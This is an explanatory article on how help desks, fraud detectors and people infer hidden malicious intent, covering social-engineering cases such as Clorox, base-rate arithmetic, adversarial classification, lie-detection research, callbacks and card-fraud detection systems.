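# Inferring concealed intent: how people and AI systems judge disguised requests

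## What does it mean to infer an intent that someone is hiding?

Concealed intent is a purpose that a requester hides from whoever decides whether to grant the request. Bank clerks, pharmacists, help-desk agents and, more recently, AI systems all handle requests from people who may have such a purpose. They can't observe it directly, but they have the request, some facts about the circumstances and perhaps a record of what the same person did before. Inferring intent means using this evidence to work out what the person probably wants, while keeping track of how probable it is.

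A caller to a company's help desk gives an employee's name, says they cannot log in and asks for a password reset. An employee back from a long holiday could make this request, but so could a thief who uses the employee's name and offers the holiday as a pretext, a false story that gives a request an innocent reason. In August 2023 someone made such calls about accounts at Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, to a help desk run by the contractor Cognizant. "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," the caller says in a transcript from Clorox's later lawsuit, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). Clorox puts the damage at $380 million. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services and that it performed them reasonably. Atkins (2026), in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over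 Login Sharing*, reported that a California judge had dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit proceed.

Such calls still work. Earlier in 2026, a hacker phoned a customer support agent at the Dutch telecoms company Odido, captured the agent's login with a fake web page and took the personal information of more than six million people (Whittaker, 2026, *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data*).

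### Intent, capability and effect

Intent is what the requester means to bring about, capability is what they are able to do, and the requested effect is what would change in the world, or in the requester's abilities, if the request were granted. The employee and the thief on the phone differ in intent but ask for the same effect, a working password to one account. The thief calls because the password would provide a capability they lack. A systems administrator, by contrast, may for years have had the capability to wreck the company without ever wanting to.

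Risk assessors make a similar distinction. They consider an adversary's capability, intent and targeting when rating the likelihood of an attack, and separately rate the harm it would do. This approach comes from the risk-assessment guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as summarised in The Art of Service's *Likelihood and Impact Determination*.

Three kinds of evidence bear on a hidden intent. The first is context, meaning the circumstances of the request, such as the channel it came through and whether the caller has proved who they are. The second is history, meaning what the same person or account did earlier. The third is the requested effect, because some effects are worth much more to a thief than to an employee. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* summarises a complaint that contains all three.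 The complaint alleges that the help-desk agents never checked the caller's identity, that the caller rang back the same day to have the same credentials reset again, and that the requests moved from passwords to the second login factor and then to the phone number that receives login codes. Whoever held that phone would have continuing control of the account.

Each of these has an innocent explanation, since people lock themselves out twice in a day and change phones. But the last request deserves more checking than a plain password reset, whoever makes it. An advisory from the FBI (2025) and partner agencies describes other attacks with the same goal, in which criminals posing as employees got help desks to move the second factor to a device the criminals controlled. In *Incidents impacting retailers*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Ellison and Whitehouse advised organisations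 to review how their help desks authenticate staff before a reset, "especially those with escalated privileges".

### How far a piece of evidence moves the odds

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for combining evidence of any of these kinds. In its odds form it reads:

odds of malice after the evidence = odds of malice before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the requester is malicious than if not. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the requester is malicious, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The odds before any evidence come from the base rate, the share of requests that are malicious.

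Suppose that one reset call in 10,000 is malicious, so that the odds start at 1 to 9,999. The help desk has a detector that flags 95% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 95, and after it the odds are 95 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.9%. The result is easier to believe in whole numbers. A million calls would divide like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
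|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Innocent | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The 9,999 innocent callers with a flag are false positives: innocent people or requests wrongly treated as malicious. The 5 malicious callers without one are false negatives: malicious people or requests wrongly treated as innocent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly malicious, here 95 out of 10,094. The detector is unlikely to be wrong about any one caller, but there are so many innocent callers that a 1% error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

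Now suppose that a flagged caller also asks for login codes to be sent to a new phone, and that malicious callers ask for this 50 times as often as innocent ones. The odds that the caller is malicious rise to 4,750 to 9,999, a probability of about 32%, up from 0.9%. The caller is still about twice as likely to be innocent as malicious. One more independent signal of the same strength would raise the probability of malice to 96%.

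Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent within each group, meaning that one signal doesn't help predict the other among malicious callers or among innocent callers. If the detector already uses a request for a phone change as a reason to flag a call, most flagged callers in both groups will have made that request. Counting it again adds almost no evidence and creates false confidence.

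### The base-rate argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic statement of this problem, and it concerns software that watches a computer network for break-ins. It starts with the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they focus on the 99% and ignore how rare the disease is, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

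Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records, so that only 20 records in a million are bad. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false alarm rate, a detector that caught only 70% of intrusions would still have 58% real alarms. But if the false alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms is what limits an intrusion detector, and that false alarms should be measured against the expected number of intrusions. He also compared published results for existing systems. Several had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though the best of those that look for known attack patterns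 came close to the target.

Axelsson acknowledges that the argument's inputs were assumptions, and one of them, that an intrusion is brief, matters a good deal for hidden intent. An impostor who uses a stolen account for weeks leaves far more than ten records, and someone who judges the whole account instead of each record starts from a better base rate. The claim about people is also less well supported than the arithmetic. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, and relied instead on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators no longer trust an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

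A stricter detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more malicious cases. Most detectors produce a score and flag cases that score above a chosen cut-off. Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from flagging nothing to flagging everything, and a detector that flags at random lies on the straight line between those two points. Suppose a stricter cut-off at the help desk catches 60% of malicious calls and flags 0.01% of innocent ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 37%, but the number of malicious calls that get through rises from 5 to 40. Which cut-off is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting time as a middle course between acting on every signal, which is expensive,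 and ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless.

Two decades after the original argument, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that researchers were still neglecting base rates. With a false positive rate of 0.37%, near the best in the literature, a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day would generate about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst cleared 12 an hour, every shift would need about 37,000 analysts. These figures treat each packet of data as a separate case, which is the least favorable way to count, and Erbacher grants that the problem is smaller for larger units such as whole sessions.

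The same review explains why published scores can look so much better than this. One set of test data consisted of 40% attacks. On that mix, the same help-desk detector would have a precision of 98%, compared with 0.9% on real calls. Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector labels correctly, is also misleading, because the help-desk detector is 99.0% accurate while a detector that never flags anyone is 99.99% accurate. Erbacher also found that some papers use "false alarm rate" for the share of innocent cases that get flagged, while others use it for the share of flags that are wrong. For the help-desk detector, those are 1% and 99%.

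### When the hidden party chooses the evidence

So far the malicious callers, like a disease, have not adapted to the test used to detect them. Ordinary classification assumes that behaviour does not change in response to the classifier. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that this assumption fails for spam, fraud and intrusions, where the people under scrutiny do adapt. Spam filters did well until spammers learned to add innocent words to their messages. This tactic is camouflage, which means making a harmful request or record of behaviour resemble those of ordinary users.

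Camouflage pushes the likelihood ratio toward 1. If malicious callers copy ordinary ones perfectly, every feature of the call is equally probable from either group, so the ratio is 1 and the call gives no evidence of intent. The detector still flags 1% of innocent callers, but now it flags only 1% of malicious ones too. Out of a million calls, it raises 10,000 alarms, of which one is correct.

Help desks have seen evidence lose its value in this way. Suppose that 90% of employees can answer the desk's security questions and only 9% of impostors can. A correct answer then cuts the odds that the caller is an impostor tenfold. Once 90% of impostors can answer too, a correct answer doesn't change the odds. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign by SCATTERED SPIDER* (2025), callers from that criminal group answered verification questions correctly in almost all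 the 2025 incidents observed. These incidents show that a correct answer is now weak evidence that a caller is genuine, but they include only callers who got through, so they don't show how many impostors the questions stopped. Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer, described similar preparation in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). He said the people who broke into the company that April "appeared as an individual, with their details". The company expected to lose about £300 million in profit before insurance and other recoveries.

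However, an adversary usually has to give something up to copy innocent behavior perfectly. Dalvi and colleagues assigned a cost to each feature the adversary changes, and defined the "minimum cost camouflage" as the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a malicious case classified as innocent. The adversary makes those changes only if the gain from the deception exceeds their cost. In their example, a spammer won't alter a message so much that it stops selling the product. A signal therefore stays useful as long as it is hard to fake. The request itself is often the hardest signal to fake, because a thief who asks only for harmless things gets nothing.

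Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, worked out what happens when both sides adapt until neither can gain by changing alone. In their model, each pattern of behaviour has a reward for the attacker, who loses a fixed amount if detected, while the defender loses something for each false alarm. The attacker ends up copying the distribution of normal behaviour, but only across the patterns with the highest rewards. An optimal strategy for the defender is to flag behaviour whose reward to an attacker exceeds a threshold, usually drawn at random from a range because an attacker could plan around a fixed one. At the help desk, if 2% of honest callers ask for a change valuable enough to tempt a thief, and every thief asks for one, the request alone has a likelihood ratio of 50, however well the thief imitates an honest caller.

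That is a reason to weigh the requested effect, though the theorem does not quite fit a help desk. It assumes that attackers keep their reward even when caught, as when a malicious app earns money for its maker before the app store removes it. But a thief gets nothing if the help desk refuses the reset. The theorem also assumes that the defender knows how much each pattern is worth to an attacker and how often honest users produce it, and few organisations know either with any precision.

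Adaptation also affects the base rate. Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, modelled people who pose as members of a group and an official who can pay to investigate them. When impostors are rare, investigating isn't worth the cost, but when the official stops, more impostors try. If the official ends up investigating only some people, the share of impostors among those who claim membership settles at the cost of a check divided by the loss that checking an impostor prevents on average. This share doesn't depend on how badly the impostors want to succeed. If a check costs £5 and exposes half of all impostors, and each one missed causes a loss of £100,000, the share is 1 in 10,000.

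If a help desk sees only one malicious call in 10,000, its own checks may therefore be the reason, and malicious calls would become more common if it stopped checking. Fearon's official never mistakes an honest person for an impostor. If the official sometimes made that error, each check would cost more than £5, and the share of impostors would settle at a higher level.

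## How well do people see through a disguised request?

A help-desk agent who doubts a caller often has little to go on except the caller's voice and story. Psychologists have measured how well people tell lies from truths with similarly little information. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged statements made by 4,435 others. In a typical study, judges watched or listened to strangers who each spoke for just under a minute, and usually half of the statements were lies. The judges had no training or polygraph and could not check what they were told. They were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly identified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

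The same judges called 39% of the truths lies, so their verdict of "lie" has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. At a help desk where one call in 10,000 is malicious, an agent's hunch would raise the probability of malice to roughly 1.2 in 10,000. It would take more than 20 independent hunches to move the odds as far as one flag from the detector in the earlier example.

Bond and DePaulo were reluctant to call this no skill at all. The difference in how honest truths and lies seem, relative to the variation among judges, is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. People do have some skill, but much too little for a gatekeeper who sees few liars to rely on.

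There is also little sign that any group does far better than the rest. Average accuracy ranged from 31% to 73% across the 292 samples that made simple lie-or-truth choices, but the extremes came from small studies, as one would expect from chance. In 20 comparisons on identical statements, people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges and auditors, did no better than anyone else. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* (Curci, Lanciano and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.04 between the two. In the 2019 paper's own experiment, 50 judges watched interviews with liars and truth-tellers. Greater confidence went with better accuracy about the truth-tellers and worse accuracy about the liars, as one would expect if people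 feel surest when they believe someone.

People who use a pretext have had time to rehearse it, and rehearsal makes a lie more believable. In *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*, Cash, Dianiska and Lane (2019) showed students clips of people describing or denying simple actions, such as bouncing a ball. Viewers were more likely to believe speakers who had rehearsed a statement three times, whether or not it was true.

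### Why the signs of lying help so little

*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) pooled 1,338 estimates of how 158 possible cues differ between liars and truth-tellers. On average, liars were a little less forthcoming and more tense, and their stories were less compelling and contained fewer of the small imperfections of ordinary speech. Many other behaviours had little or no link to lying. Avoiding eye contact is the most widely believed cue, but it is among the useless ones. In a worldwide survey that Cash and colleagues describe, most respondents in 51 of 58 countries thought that liars avoid eye contact.

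People might therefore fail because they watch for the wrong cues, or because liars and truth-tellers behave much alike. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested both explanations in four meta-analyses, and the evidence favoured the second. The differences reported in the literature are modest, and *Lessons From Pinocchio*, a later simulation study, suggests that publication bias and small samples have greatly inflated many of them. If so, teaching people better cues can't help much.

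Some psychologists have replied that people do detect lies, but only unconsciously. In two experiments by ten Brinke and colleagues, indirect measures separated liars from truth-tellers better than a direct question did. But this apparent advantage arose largely because the control groups, who answered directly, did so poorly, as Levine (2019) showed in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*. Relative to chance, they scored −0.23 and −0.01 standard deviations, which is unusually bad. The indirect measures scored 0.32 and 0.27, below the average of about 0.40 for direct judgement across the literature. Levine also objected that the unconscious mind has no better signal to work with than the conscious mind. He granted that a different set of experiments, by Reinhard and colleagues, made a stronger case, but attempts to replicate them had failed. Overall,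 he counted five findings in favour of the idea and four against.

All of this evidence comes from laboratories, and mostly from people watching recordings. *Deceptively Simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) notes that liar and judge interacted in only 9% of the studies in the 2006 meta-analysis. In its own experiment, 51 people lied to one another face to face about their opinions, with £50 prizes for the most credible speaker and the most accurate judge. Better liars were also better at spotting lies. The paper also cites evidence that the outcome of an encounter depends more on the liar's skill than on the judge's. This is a problem for a help desk, which can train its staff but can't control who calls.

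### Belief as the default

Levine proposed truth-default theory to explain why people so often believe what they hear. It holds that people accept what others tell them without considering whether it is true, until something triggers suspicion. Triggers include an obvious motive to lie, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, a manner that seems dishonest, and a warning from someone else.

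Levine considers this default adaptive, because most people are honest most of the time and cooperation depends on taking them at their word. In the IAI essay *When to believe lies*, he calls checking every incoming piece of information "an unthinkable burden". The default also suits a help desk, where nearly every caller is genuine. But an agent who believed everyone would miss every impostor, and dishonest people can seek out the places where people are most trusting.

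Suspicion doesn't easily remove the bias. Levine reports that in his first deception experiment, with McCornack in 1990, even people who had been made highly suspicious still leaned toward belief. Other researchers doubt that belief is a fixed starting point. In Street's account, people who lack good evidence about a statement rely on what they know of the situation, so they lean toward disbelief where they expect lies. Bond and DePaulo's results partly fit this account, because the professionals were more sceptical than the students, though no more accurate. Both accounts suggest that raising a gatekeeper's general suspicion mostly leads them to disbelieve more people, without making them better at telling who is lying.

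People also have a social reason not to doubt each other. Bond and DePaulo argue that people avoid calling a statement a lie because they see this as an accusation about the whole person. In their data, judges who were talking to the speaker rated 65% of statements true, compared with about 56% for judges watching someone else's conversation.

### Facts and questions that separate liars from others

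Levine stresses that the 54% figure holds only where judges must decide on the spot from a speaker's behaviour. Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch lies that way. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) summarises a study in which Park and colleagues asked people how they had discovered a lie they remembered. Third parties were the main source in 32% of cases and physical evidence in 18%, while 8% came out through an unprompted confession. Only 15% of the lies came to light as the liar told them, and 40% took more than a week. These results show that detection usually depends on information from outside the conversation, but they cover only lies that people eventually found out about, so they can't show how many were never discovered.

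In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006), Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues tested whether interviewers judge suspects more accurately when trained in how to use their evidence. Eighty-two police trainees each questioned one mock suspect about a staged theft. They had some evidence against every suspect, guilty or innocent. Half of the trainees had learned to hold back the evidence at first, let the suspect talk freely and then ask about the details it concerned. Innocent suspects have no reason to avoid those details and tend to mention them, while guilty suspects tend to omit or deny them and so contradict evidence the interviewer has not yet revealed. The trained group judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the untrained group.

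If the trained group's errors fell evenly on liars and truth-tellers, they would be almost six times as likely to judge a liar to be lying as a truth-teller. The technique improved accuracy by changing what liars said, so interviewers didn't need to read their faces. But the result comes from only 41 trained interviewers, and the technique requires the interviewer to know a fact without the suspect realizing it. A help-desk agent might know such a fact, like the office where an employee works, but would lose the advantage by reading out the record and asking the caller to confirm it.

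Even without evidence, interviewers can use unexpected questions to make liars and truth-tellers answer differently. In an experiment by Vrij and colleagues, described by Cash and colleagues, interviewers asked for things that liars had not prepared, such as a drawing of the layout of a place they claimed to have visited. Truth-tellers could answer from memory. The answers were enough to classify 80% of liars and truth-tellers correctly, for a ratio of about 4. Such questions work only while they are unexpected, and impostors who call help desks have already learned to answer the standard ones.

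### Watching for bad intent at airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used behaviour detection officers to watch airport passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception, and to send those who showed enough of them for extra screening. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the programme in *TSA Should Limit Future Funding for Behavior Detection Activities* (2013). The TSA had spent about $900 million on it since 2007. The GAO reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies and concluded that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. It also found that the TSA's own validation study was too flawed to show that the programme worked.

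The agency then revised its list of indicators. In a second review, in 2017, the GAO found no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 on the new list. Neither review was a field trial, so they show that the programme lacked support but don't prove that it never caught anyone. Success still seems very unlikely, because attackers are far rarer among air passengers than impostors are among help-desk callers, and many innocent passengers are anxious. Bond and DePaulo found that people with a strong motive to be believed look less honest even when they are telling the truth, and a traveller whom an officer has pulled aside has that motive.

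### How pretext, authority and urgency work

Social engineering means getting access, money or information by manipulating people instead of attacking machines. Research on lying helps explain why its standard tools don't require the impostor to be a gifted actor. A believable pretext gives the target no reason for suspicion. A claim of authority makes doubt harder to voice, because the target would have to challenge a manager or a bank official. Urgency leaves no time for the slow checks that expose most lies.

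Junger and colleagues asked a random sample of 2,864 Dutch people about 11 kinds of fraud, most of it online. About 16% had been victims during 2020, by far most often in online purchases. The researchers then asked people to describe their most important experience in their own words, and got usable answers from 934 near victims, who had encountered an attempt but lost nothing.

Of those near victims, 69% said they recognised the fraud from what they knew about fraud, often because they had learned about it from the news or knew what a bank would never ask. Mistakes in the story, such as a message from a "daughter" to someone without children, alerted 28%. Distrust that they often couldn't explain was reported by 26%, one of whom recalled that the other person "insisted so much". Among actual victims, 78% had noticed nothing wrong. The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the near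 victims, because people can report a failed attempt only if they realised it was one.

The clues also differ in how easily a criminal could remove them. Junger and colleagues point out that fraudsters could correct many factual mistakes with a little effort. A relative's behavior is much harder to imitate. When the fraudster posed as a friend or family member in need, 47% of near victims relied on private knowledge of how that person behaves, with remarks such as "my father would never do that", compared with fewer than 4% in other kinds of fraud. A company's help desk rarely knows its callers, so it has little of this knowledge to use.

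### What training and AI have changed

Employers spend heavily on training staff to recognise phishing emails, which try to get the reader to click a harmful link. In the largest recent test, this training helped only slightly. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. Over eight months, the researchers sent them ten simulated phishing campaigns. They randomly assigned employees to receive either no training or one of several kinds, shown after a mistaken click. Trained employees failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Having recently completed the annual security course made no measurable difference.

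The pretext mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an email password, but about 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. Most people who saw the training page spent a minute or less on it, so the experiment is a fair test of training as busy hospital staff receive it, but it shows less about what careful teaching could achieve. Junger and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which some training methods had very large effects. Even so, an organisation can't rely on a gain of 1.7 points if one employee's click is enough to cause a breach.

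AI has removed some of the clues that people do notice. Several of the Dutch near victims mentioned typing errors, clumsy style or poor command of the language, and a language model makes few such errors. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested phishing emails on 101 participants in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Emails that an AI system had researched and written for each recipient got 54% of them to click, the same share as emails by human experts, while generic phishing emails got 12%. The sample was small, but the result matters because the time criminals needed to research each target used to limit how many people could receive a convincing message.

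Voices have lost much of their value as evidence too. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners heard recordings of real people and AI copies of their voices. They took a copy for the same person as the original about 80% of the time, and recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. The listeners didn't know the speakers, and they knew they were being tested. A parent may know a child's voice better, but a parent who gets a frightening call isn't listening for flaws. Both experiments used systems that are now old, so they probably understate the problem.

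### Confirming the request through a second channel

A person who receives a request can guard against an impostor without spotting the lie, by ending the conversation and contacting the supposed requester another way, such as by calling the number the company already has on file. This works even if the impostor controls everything about the first call, including a perfect copy of the employee's voice, because the real employee answers the second call.

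Calling back can stop most impostors even if the agent can't tell them from employees during the original call, which then has a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose that 98% of genuine employees confirm their request when the agent calls back, and that only 2% of impostors have also taken over the employee's phone. A successful confirmation then cuts the odds of malice by a factor of 49. Out of a million calls with 100 impostors, 2 impostors get through. The drawback is that about 20,000 employees can't be reached and need another way to prove who they are.

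A callback rule also deals with the pressures that make people give in. If the agent must call back every time, doing so doesn't accuse the caller of lying, and the caller's rank or hurry is no reason to skip it. The agent no longer has to judge whether the caller is honest, which people do badly. In the terms of the earlier discussion of camouflage, the rule also raises the minimum effort an impostor needs to pass.

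Few people check with the supposed sender unprompted. In the Dutch survey, only 43 of the near victims, under 5%, contacted the person or organisation that the fraudster was impersonating. Among victims who thought someone could have prevented the fraud, 4% said they should have made this check. One wrote that he or she should first have asked "my son" whether the WhatsApp message was real.

One result in that survey seems to count against checking, but it is weak evidence about whether calling the real bank works. Relying on knowledge of fraud was associated with a lower likelihood of having been a victim of any fraud that year (by a factor of 0.43), while every other strategy, including verification, was associated with a higher likelihood (by a factor of 1.6 or more). But Junger and colleagues counted people as verifiers only if they hadn't also recognised the fraud from knowledge. The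 category also included people who questioned the fraudster and a few who were saved by luck, such as one whose link didn't work. The result probably arose because people who recognise a fraud at once have no reason to check, while those who don't recognise it are more exposed to the next one.

Callbacks have limits, however. The contact details must come from a record that predates the request, because a number the caller supplies leads back to the caller. For the same reason, changing the number on file needs stricter proof than the requests that number will later be used to confirm. In investment fraud, there may be no impersonated person to call, and a victim who believes the story will confirm the payment when the bank calls. Banks therefore also look for signs of a scam in the transactions themselves. Finally, a callback establishes only that the request came from the right person,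 so it won't expose an employee who asks for files under their own name but hides what they want them for.

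## How do fraud detectors find bad intent in a record of transactions?

Card issuers judge most payments without speaking to anyone, using a few facts about the purchase, such as the amount, time and shop, and a record of what the customer bought before. Usually they want to know whether the person using the card is its owner. In 2025 British banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take without the account holder's authorisation, but criminals still took £703 million, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which the industry's trade body compiles from its members' data.

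### One payment through the system

Suppose someone buys a £600 phone online with a customer's card number. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, described the checks on such a payment, based on a system their industrial partner used every day. The issuer's server first confirms that the card is active and that the balance and spending limit cover the purchase. Blocking rules then refuse plainly suspect payments, such as one made through an unsecured website. These rules must run within milliseconds, so they don't use the customer's history. Investigators write them narrowly, because every wrongly blocked payment turns away an honest customer. If the phone order passes, the issuer authorises it. In this design, most of the analysis happens after authorisation, when the card can still be blocked before the next purchase.

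The system then compares the order with the customer's own average weekly spending, number of purchases per day and usual shops. A £600 order is ordinary in general but odd for someone who has never spent more than £80 online. Another method, peer group analysis, groups customers with similar profiles and looks for people who behave differently from their group. If many similar customers also buy phones that week, a new model has probably gone on sale, and the order is less suspicious.

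Detectors also consider the time and distance between recent purchases. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give the example of a rule that assigns a fraud score of 0.95 when the previous purchase was on another continent less than an hour earlier. Links to other accounts can add evidence that the customer's own record doesn't contain. If the order came from a device on which several cards had recently been used, and their owners then reported fraud, it would look suspicious even if the amount and timing were normal. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, the anti-fraud companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin describe pooled data that connects accounts and transactions across institutions, and checks on user behavior that can detect anomalies even when the login details are valid.

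A stolen card often produces several of these signals at once, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would exaggerate the evidence. A statistical model instead learns from past cases how the signals combine. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used a random forest of 100 decision trees, each of which estimates the risk. They trained each tree on all the frauds in the training data and a similar number of randomly chosen genuine payments. This keeps genuine payments from vastly outnumbering the rare frauds, but it also makes the score a ranking of payments by risk rather than a literal probability.

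The threshold for checking a card depends on how many cards investigators have time to check. In the paper's experiments, they could check 100 a day, so the system sent them the riskiest 100. An investigator calls the cardholder and asks about the payment. If the customer didn't make it, the bank blocks the card and the investigator reviews its other recent payments. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* explains that newer systems can text the cardholder about payments with very high scores, without involving an investigator. This is faster but can reduce customers' trust. Either way, the score only has to pick out the customers most worth asking, not establish that a payment is fraudulent.

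### Rare frauds, late labels and changing behaviour

The public dataset described in *Credit card fraud detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015) covers two days of European card payments in September 2013 and contains only 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions, or one in 579. The help-desk detector from the earlier example, which catches 95% of malicious cases and flags 1% of innocent ones, would raise about 3,300 alerts on this data, of which 467 would be correct. Its precision would be 14%, compared with 0.9% at the help desk, because fraud is much more common here than malicious cases are there (one in 10,000). But it would still raise about 1,650 alerts a day, too many for a team that can check 100 cards a day.

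For this reason Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue that the most important measure of a fraud model is its precision among the cards that investigators check. Researchers more often report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random fraud above a random genuine payment. The two measures can rank models very differently. A model trained only on cases that investigators had checked was by far the worst at ranking all payments, yet it found more frauds among the top 100 cards than a model trained on all the available labels. Precision also rose and fell with the number of frauds. Every model they tracked had its highest precision in February 2015, when the most cards were compromised, so a manager who watched precision alone could have mistaken a change in the base rate for an improvement in the software.

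A model learns to detect fraud from past payments labelled as fraudulent or genuine. Investigators supply some labels within a day, but only for cards the system had already flagged. For the rest, the bank waits for customers to dispute payments, and after perhaps a month without a complaint it treats a payment as genuine. If a customer never notices a fraud, it is labelled genuine in the training data. Card issuers set deadlines for disputes, which limits how long the bank must wait for these labels, as *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes.

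The investigated cases are more recent than the full record but less representative. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues got the best results by training one model on each and averaging their scores, which beat training a single model on everything. A standard statistical correction for unrepresentative data made the alerts less precise, because it gave the least weight to the payments most likely to be frauds. None of these methods helps detect a kind of fraud that the system never flags and customers never report.

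Old labels are a poorer guide to current payments because customers spend differently during holidays and criminals change their methods. In the same study, a hypothetical model with correct labels for the latest week of payments did better than one whose data was a week older. Before labels arrive, a bank may see that payments have changed without knowing why. Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro (2019) observed in *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* that the cause could be a popular sale item, which produces more false positives, or a real attack, which produces more false negatives. Their software reports which events and features explain the change, so that a person can judge the cause.

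Models trained on labelled fraud often outperform models that only look for unusual transactions. According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, this advantage is clearest for attacks that were already under way when the model was trained. Models trained on labelled fraud therefore work best against fraud that someone has already recognised.

### The game between detector and adversary

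Software that adapts to changing behaviour usually treats the change as independent of the detector. Dalvi and colleagues modelled detection as a game in which the detector and the person trying to evade it respond to each other, an early example of a strategic model of actions chosen to mislead. Their detector is a spam filter that applies Bayes' rule to a message's features, adding the logarithms of the likelihood ratios to get a score.

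The adversary knows how the filter works and gives each message that would be flagged the minimum cost camouflage described earlier, provided that the gain from getting the message through exceeds the cost.

The filter then adapts to this strategy. For each message it receives, it works out which malicious messages the adversary would have turned into this one, and recalculates how likely the message is to come from the adversary:

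P(message seen | malicious) = sum of P(original | malicious) over every original that the adversary would turn into this message

If a few reassuring words bring a message's score just below the threshold, the message becomes more suspicious, because disguised spam would look like this.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Before the attack, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the filter designed to account for the attack missed 93 and flagged no genuine messages. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the other filter missed 164.

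These results depend on the generous assumptions that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer wrongly believed it faced the ordinary filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that attackers know the classifier perfectly, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about it to defeat it. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that disguised spam in one round became suspicious in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and then they became useful again.

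British card fraud data fits the idea that detection makes criminals give something up. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, and UK Finance attributes part of the fall to stronger customer authentication, such as one-time passcodes. But criminals made up for much of this by committing more fraud, with 44% more cases in 2025 than in 2018 and total losses only 11% lower. A fall in the average loss can therefore overstate a bank's success. The figures can't show how far criminals chose smaller amounts to avoid detection.

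### Money laundering, where no one complains

Money launderers move the proceeds of crime to make them look lawful. The account holder authorises each transfer, the amount may be ordinary, and often nobody disputes the transfer because nobody loses money through it. A consultancy payment from one company to another looks the same whether or not any consulting took place. The evidence lies in where the money came from and where it goes next, which the bank may not be able to see. Investigators therefore depend on linkage, which means knowing that several accounts belong to the same person or group.

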